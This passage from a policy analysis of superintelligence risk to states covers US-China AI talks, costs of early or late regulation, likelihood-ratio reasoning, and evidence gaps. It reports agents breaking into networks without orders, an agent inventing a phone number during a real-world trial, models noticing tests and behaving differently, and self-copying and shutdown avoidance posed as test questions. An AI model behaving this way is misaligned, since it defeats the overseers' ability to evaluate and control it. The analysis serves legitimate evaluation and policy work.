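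On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

None of this was a response to superintelligence, but a government facing an ASI emergency would probably use the same powers. If the ruling stands, a defence secretary can treat the refusals a company trains into its model as a security risk and exclude the company from defence work. Because such refusals could also block a coup, powers that a country creates to protect itself from AI could make a coup easier.

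### Summits and bans

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify any. China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

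The incident channel may prove the most useful result. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry without orders, the United States could use the channel to admit it before China mistook the intrusion for an attack. This would work only if the company noticed what its agent was doing and told the US government in time, but OpenAI took months to inform Australia.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That would be much faster than the response to nuclear weapons. Countries did not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

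In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A ban that every country obeyed would remove the danger, and no country would have to race to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring to prove they were complying. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers, so a ban enforced by watching large data centres would gradually stop working.

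They have more hope for joint research on safety, which might succeed even if every treaty failed. Whoever built ASI first would then be more likely to know how to control it. The two governments would have to decide which research was safe to share, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

### The costs of waiting

Ordinary legislation is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of AI that the proposal had hardly considered. American lawmaking may be slower. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer the normal process, admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the US government is bad at it. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many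 agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, Congress had not acted even on measures that people on both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

Waiting is especially dangerous when a mistake can't be undone. A country can rebuild its benefits system after a cyberattack and learn from the experience, but it may never recover from a ruler with an obedient robot army or an ASI that nobody can switch off. Resilience therefore protects a state much better against ordinary misuse than against the worst outcomes.

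The warning may also come too late. In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to many technologies. A young technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are obvious the technology is everywhere. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments, which treat nuclear deterrence as reliable because it has not failed yet, could become just as complacent about AI after a few years of well-behaved systems.

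But acting too early can also do harm. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. If governments had turned that pause into a lasting ban, the world would have missed several years of scientific discoveries. The next few generations of models did not cause the catastrophes that the ban would have been meant to prevent.

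To address this problem, "Radical Optionality" proposes that governments build up their capacity now and keep their options open. A government could hire people who understand the models, require companies to report dangerous abilities and serious incidents, and pass a law in advance that says when it may stop a release and how a company can appeal. Such a law might have made the Fable 5 ban shorter or unnecessary. The government would leave its strongest powers unused until there was good evidence for using them. The weakness is that whoever wins the next election would inherit those powers and could use them against critics.

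### When the remedy adds to the risk

Suppose there is a 5% chance that ASI does a country a harm of size 100, on a scale where 100 is total disaster. The expected loss is

0.05 × 100 = 5

A policy that averts a tenth of this risk gains 0.5. If the same policy also provokes a race that adds one percentage point of risk, it costs

0.01 × 100 = 1

and leaves the country worse off by 0.5. The policy breaks even only if the original risk was 10%. The table compares it with two others. Repairs avert the same tenth without provoking anyone, and a race for a commanding lead averts far more of the risk but adds the same one point. The numbers are all invented.

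| Policy | Net gain if the risk is 5% | Net gain if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that avert a tenth of the risk | +0.5 | +2 |
| A policy that averts a tenth and adds one point | −0.5 | +1 |
| A race that averts 40% and adds one point | +1 | +7 |

If the risk is 5%, a government can help or do harm depending on which policy it chooses. Two officials who agree on that figure can therefore disagree completely about what to do. Repairs can also win support from officials who disagree about the risk, such as one who puts it at 5% and another who puts it at 20%.

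The last row is roughly how Aschenbrenner sees a race. Rendall and his co-authors would dispute both of its inputs. If the race averted only a tenth of a 20% risk and added five percentage points of new risk, it would raise the overall risk by 3 points instead of lowering it by 7. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, which is a reason to begin with measures that are unlikely to provoke a rival. Repairs are also useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

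Building capacity early works like insurance. Say it costs 0.2, and lets a government avert 30% of the harm whenever a warning comes in time. If that happens in half of the dangerous cases, the gain is

5 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.55

But if the new powers raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, and that is also a disaster of size 100, the country loses 0.45 overall. So it matters a great deal whether courts and a legislature can still restrain whoever holds those powers.

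## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

An observation supports one view over the other only if it is more likely under that view. Most of the evidence people cite, including record scores on AI tests and the fact that no AI has yet brought down a government, is about equally likely under both. Some tests would distinguish the two views much better, but by December 2026 nobody had published results from the most useful ones.

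### How much an observation counts

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

probability of the observation if the case for is right ÷ probability of the observation if the case against is right

Here "the case for" means that the first four premises are true, so that by the end of 2031 ASI exists and either someone uses it to overpower, capture or disable a state, or it does so itself. A ratio above 1 supports the case for, a ratio below 1 supports the case against, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

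Suppose the chance of a new record on some programming test this year is 95% if the case for is right and 90% if it is wrong. A record would then be about 1.06 times as likely if the case for is right, so someone who gave that case a 20% probability should raise it to about 21% after seeing one. Real benchmark records are probably about as weak as evidence, because both sides expect them. In a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

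A high score may not show that a model has the skill being tested. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding that when researchers hid one of the possible answers, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training. Low scores can also mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent able to do a job may fail a test because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

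The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence so far, because few people who accept the case for a near-term threat expected a government to fall by 2026. Suppose they gave a 95% chance of getting this far safely, and sceptics gave nearly 100%. Someone who started with a 20% probability that the case for a near-term threat is right would then lower it to about 19%. The evidence gets stronger the longer no catastrophe occurs. If the case for a near-term threat implied only a 40% chance of reaching the middle of 2030 without a disaster, getting there safely would cut the 20% to about 9%.

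### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The observations and ratios in this illustration are invented.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| An AI chooses and completes a valuable research project alone | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
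| An AI breaks into a ministry past an alert security team | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Rivals copy the leading model within two months | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |

The order makes no difference, because 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 in any order. But multiplying is correct only if the observations are independent under each view. Suppose the same AI did the research and the break-in, and anyone who knew about the research would have half expected it to be good at hacking. The break-in then adds little evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 1.2 instead of 3. The total becomes 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.2, and the answer falls from 43% to 23%.

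Counting one new model's good scores on five benchmarks as five separate pieces of evidence is a common form of double counting. Epoch AI found that scores on tests of mathematics and computer use rise and fall with scores on programming tests, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If each score had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying all five would raise a 20% probability to 65%, while counting them as one would raise it to 27%.

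Expert opinion can also be double counted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift towards earlier AGI dates across surveys, prediction markets and computer models as a strong signal, but warns that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt brought his dates forward after reading METR's report on Anthropic, so the two should not count as separate reasons to worry. Sceptics double count too when they cite flat productivity figures, steady employment and cautious hospitals as separate evidence, since all three may be signs of the same slow adoption.

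### One or more tests for each premise

A good test could produce evidence against either view, and the table gives at least one such test for each premise. Neither side has published most of its expected results as formal predictions, but they follow from its arguments.

| Premise | Test | If the case for is right | If the case against is right | Seen by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI within five years | AI runs a research programme without human direction | It happens by about 2028 | People still choose the direction in 2031 | No known case |
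| ASI could overpower a state | AI breaks into government networks that a skilled team is defending | It usually succeeds | The team usually stops it | No published test |
| | AI changes the opinions of a whole population | The change lasts a year or more | It fades, or rival campaigns cancel it | Large effects in single conversations, mostly gone within 10 months |
| | One developer gains a lead that rivals cannot close | The gap grows once AI does the research | Rivals stay within about a year | Gaps of about 3 to 9 months between countries, possibly growing |
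| Someone would use it, or it would act itself | An agent pursues a goal after its job has ended | This becomes more common in abler models | Better training removes it | Break-ins without orders, mostly to finish a task |
| Institutions would not adapt in time | Days that public bodies take to repair flaws and restore services | Repairs fall further behind attacks | Defenders with AI catch up | Some British benefits services still offline after a week |
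| Treating ASI as a security threat does more good than harm | What happens after a government uses security powers | Weak systems improve and rivals do not speed up | Defenders lose tools and rivals race | Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks |

Autonomous research is the most important test for the first premise, and existing milestones fall short of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that the system does well-defined tasks under human direction. That same month, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

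Kapoor and his co-authors propose running such a test by giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world and then reading the records of what it did. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, avoidably, because it forgot where it had stored some login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. In a comparable test of research, evaluators would give an AI a budget but no topic, and outside experts would judge a year later whether it had chosen well. One success would show that autonomous research was possible but not how often to expect it.

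It also matters whether one speed-up leads to further speed-ups. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold for a self-sustaining loop as a number, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. AI could double a company's pace without reaching that threshold, because the gain might be a one-off. A rise from two times to three and then five would therefore be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than the doubled pace at Anthropic, especially if the company's stock of chips had grown no faster than before.

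A government could run the network test this year by letting a leading model attack a real ministry on a date that the security staff did not know, with people ready to stop the attack before it did harm. Suppose the attack has a 70% chance of success if the case for a near-term threat is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. An official who thought that case 20% likely to be right would move to 47% after a success and 9% after a failure. The target has to be well defended, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect small agencies to be in danger, so a successful attack on one would not help tell the two views apart.

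To test persuasion over a long period with competition, researchers would have to follow a random sample of voters for a year while opposing sides used equally good AI, which no experiment has done. The effects in existing experiments faded, which is modest evidence against the idea that AI could reshape a country's opinions, but none of those experiments tested years of daily advice from a trusted chatbot.

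The size of companies' leads also favours the sceptics for now. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one American company is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. When the AI Futures Project checked this in early 2026, it found the leading American companies only zero to two months apart. But both views allow for a close race before AI does most of the research, so the gap will be much more informative if one company automates its research first.

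Repair times may be the most neglected of these measures. A ministry doesn't need an AI company's permission to record how many days it takes to install an urgent patch or restore a service. If the median fell from 20 days to two while attackers needed one day, the ministry would still be exposed, but the trend would support the view that institutions can adapt.

Some thresholds could come sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete multiweek software projects alone or automates more than half of AI research. The best models can now do one-week tasks about half the time. If the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach three-week tasks by mid-2027, though they would still fail half the time. According to National Law Review, one developer's model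 led 26% of the company's internal research and development tasks by August 2026. But governments should not respond automatically when a threshold is crossed. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed.

### Who has forecast AI better

The best tests have not been done yet, but we can check which side has predicted AI more accurately so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their forecasts on the first 38 of 172 questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then.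 On four AI questions, including that one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

The experts gave the gold medal about 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. But experts on climate technology also expected fast progress, and did worse than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the true price was $7.50. Experts may simply expect their own field to advance quickly, and so seem insightful only when it does. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions.

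Other forecasts have missed in both directions. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected very powerful AI by 2030 or soon after, predicted how the year would end. The table compares their median forecasts with the results reported by Epoch AI.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
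| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 81% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. This counts against the idea that enthusiasts always exaggerate AI's effects outside the laboratory. But revenue measures what customers will pay, not whether AI has changed how a court or an army works.

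AI forecasts have a long history of being too early. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring them in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable indicators had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Between April and November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans from 2028 to 2030. His co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both moved theirs back from 2031, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033.

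Even a careful forecaster can overshoot after a surprise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the best models would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by December. By March a new model was already at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR put the best models at about a working week. That is above her first forecast and well below her second, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

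The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A hit rate is weak evidence of forecasting skill unless the forecaster also gave probabilities, because anyone can score well by predicting only what is already likely, such as faster chips next year.

A good short-term forecasting record is also a poor guide to whom to believe about superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that extended existing trends, so for forecasts of the next year or two, a ministry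 might do as well using such a rule as consulting a panel of experts.

### Opponents looking for a test together

If past forecasts can't settle the question, the two sides could try to agree in advance on what evidence would. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

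In the joint statement that followed, both sides agreed that AI would probably not match top humans at everything before 2029. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of that year. So if AI agents keep making silly mistakes until 2029, that will be only weak evidence against the *AI 2027* group's view, and if AI beats every current benchmark, that will be only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's. The two sides said they were working together on measures that would separate their views earlier.

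Both sides signed a forecast that AI would not be discovering new science by itself in early 2029, and that forecast already looks too cautious. Even so, AI's mathematical results in 2026 give the case for a near-term threat some support, because they favour the side that thought such discoveries more likely. *AI 2027* gave a substantial chance to AI that could do virtually everything within a few years, which implies a higher chance of early discoveries than Narayanan and Kapoor would have given.

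In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics and had them read and argue for about eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

The institute then looked for events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds. One of the most useful questions was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would, on average, have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Much of their disagreement was about how fast change would come and how the world generally works. Their estimates were much closer, roughly 40% and 30%, for a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand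 years.

This is discouraging, but the study concerned extinction-level disasters by 2100, while the claim about states concerns the years before 2032. The study also took place before agents attacked outside companies in 2026. Asking similar groups again would show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

### Making companies report the evidence

A few companies hold most of the evidence on self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But they also find that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how many chips they give to experiments run by AI, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas. A system that sets its own agenda or designs its successors could therefore exist without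 outsiders knowing.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to fill the gap. They include the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, the share of spending that goes to computing instead of people, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. Some of these measures would help separate the two views. If human judgment still limits the pace of research, a company has good reason to keep hiring researchers as its AI improves, but if AI is replacing that judgment, the company could cut its research staff and still make faster progress.

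Chan and his co-authors stress that each measure can be misleading on its own. For example, a company might spend a larger share on computing because it was training a bigger model, not because AI had replaced anyone. They recommend combining measures, and suggest that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

Several proposals would make some reporting compulsory. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. DiMolfetta (2026) reports on a similar plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. California's governor has gone further, recommending continuous independent oversight and a power to limit how much computing a company gives to AI that does AI research.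 To enforce such a limit, the state would have to measure that computing, which would give it one of the most useful indicators. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the OpenAI plan depends on measures of self-improvement and loss of control that do not exist yet and could take years to develop. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* criticizes the public's need to rely on faith in the companies, but doubts that policymakers could design good safety standards now. These are good reasons not to write a precise threshold into law, but weaker objections to reporting staff numbers and computing use, which companies already track to pay wages and bills.

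National reporting would not reveal what a rival country was doing. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify any future limits on automated AI research. Verification would give each government better evidence about the other than speeches and leaked benchmark scores.

### What the public cannot see

Four things make public evidence weaker than it looks: redactions, unreleased models, models that notice tests and secret use by states.

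In METR's report on Anthropic, the company removed most of the material that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can infer little from the removal, because a company would want to hide commercial secrets whether its AI was about to improve very rapidly or had nearly stopped improving. They therefore have to judge METR's honesty and competence instead of the evidence. That is reasonable up to a point, since an evaluator that has full access and isn't paid for good news deserves more trust than a company evaluating itself. But in an earlier case, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

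Public tests also lag behind the best private models. Companies have always delayed releases to test their models, and the US government can now lengthen that delay. ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. At the recent pace, a model six months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about three times as long. The public might then mistake a pause in releases for a halt in progress.

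A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, which makes the result unreliable. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions while they ran, until American regulators exposed it in 2015. In one set of tests from a 2025 safety assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts. A model can also suspect this without writing it down.

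Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9%. A failure is alarming in both cases, so a model's ability to recognise tests mainly makes a pass weaker evidence of safety.

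States have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Mathematicians at British intelligence had invented public-key encryption, which now protects most online payments, by 1973. The government did not reveal this until 1997, long after academics had reinvented it. An intelligence service that could use AI to break into any ministry would probably keep quiet for as long as it could, so the lack of public cases is very weak evidence that no such service exists.

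Secret evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. The public knows of the NSA's reported test of Mythos mainly from one senator's remark. Officials who have seen the full results may be right to be more worried, but the officials who wrongly believed in the missile gap had secret evidence too. A legislature could ask its intelligence agencies to record dated, classified forecasts about AI, with probabilities, and have a committee grade them each year. Voters could then learn whether the people who had seen the evidence were usually right, without seeing it themselves.
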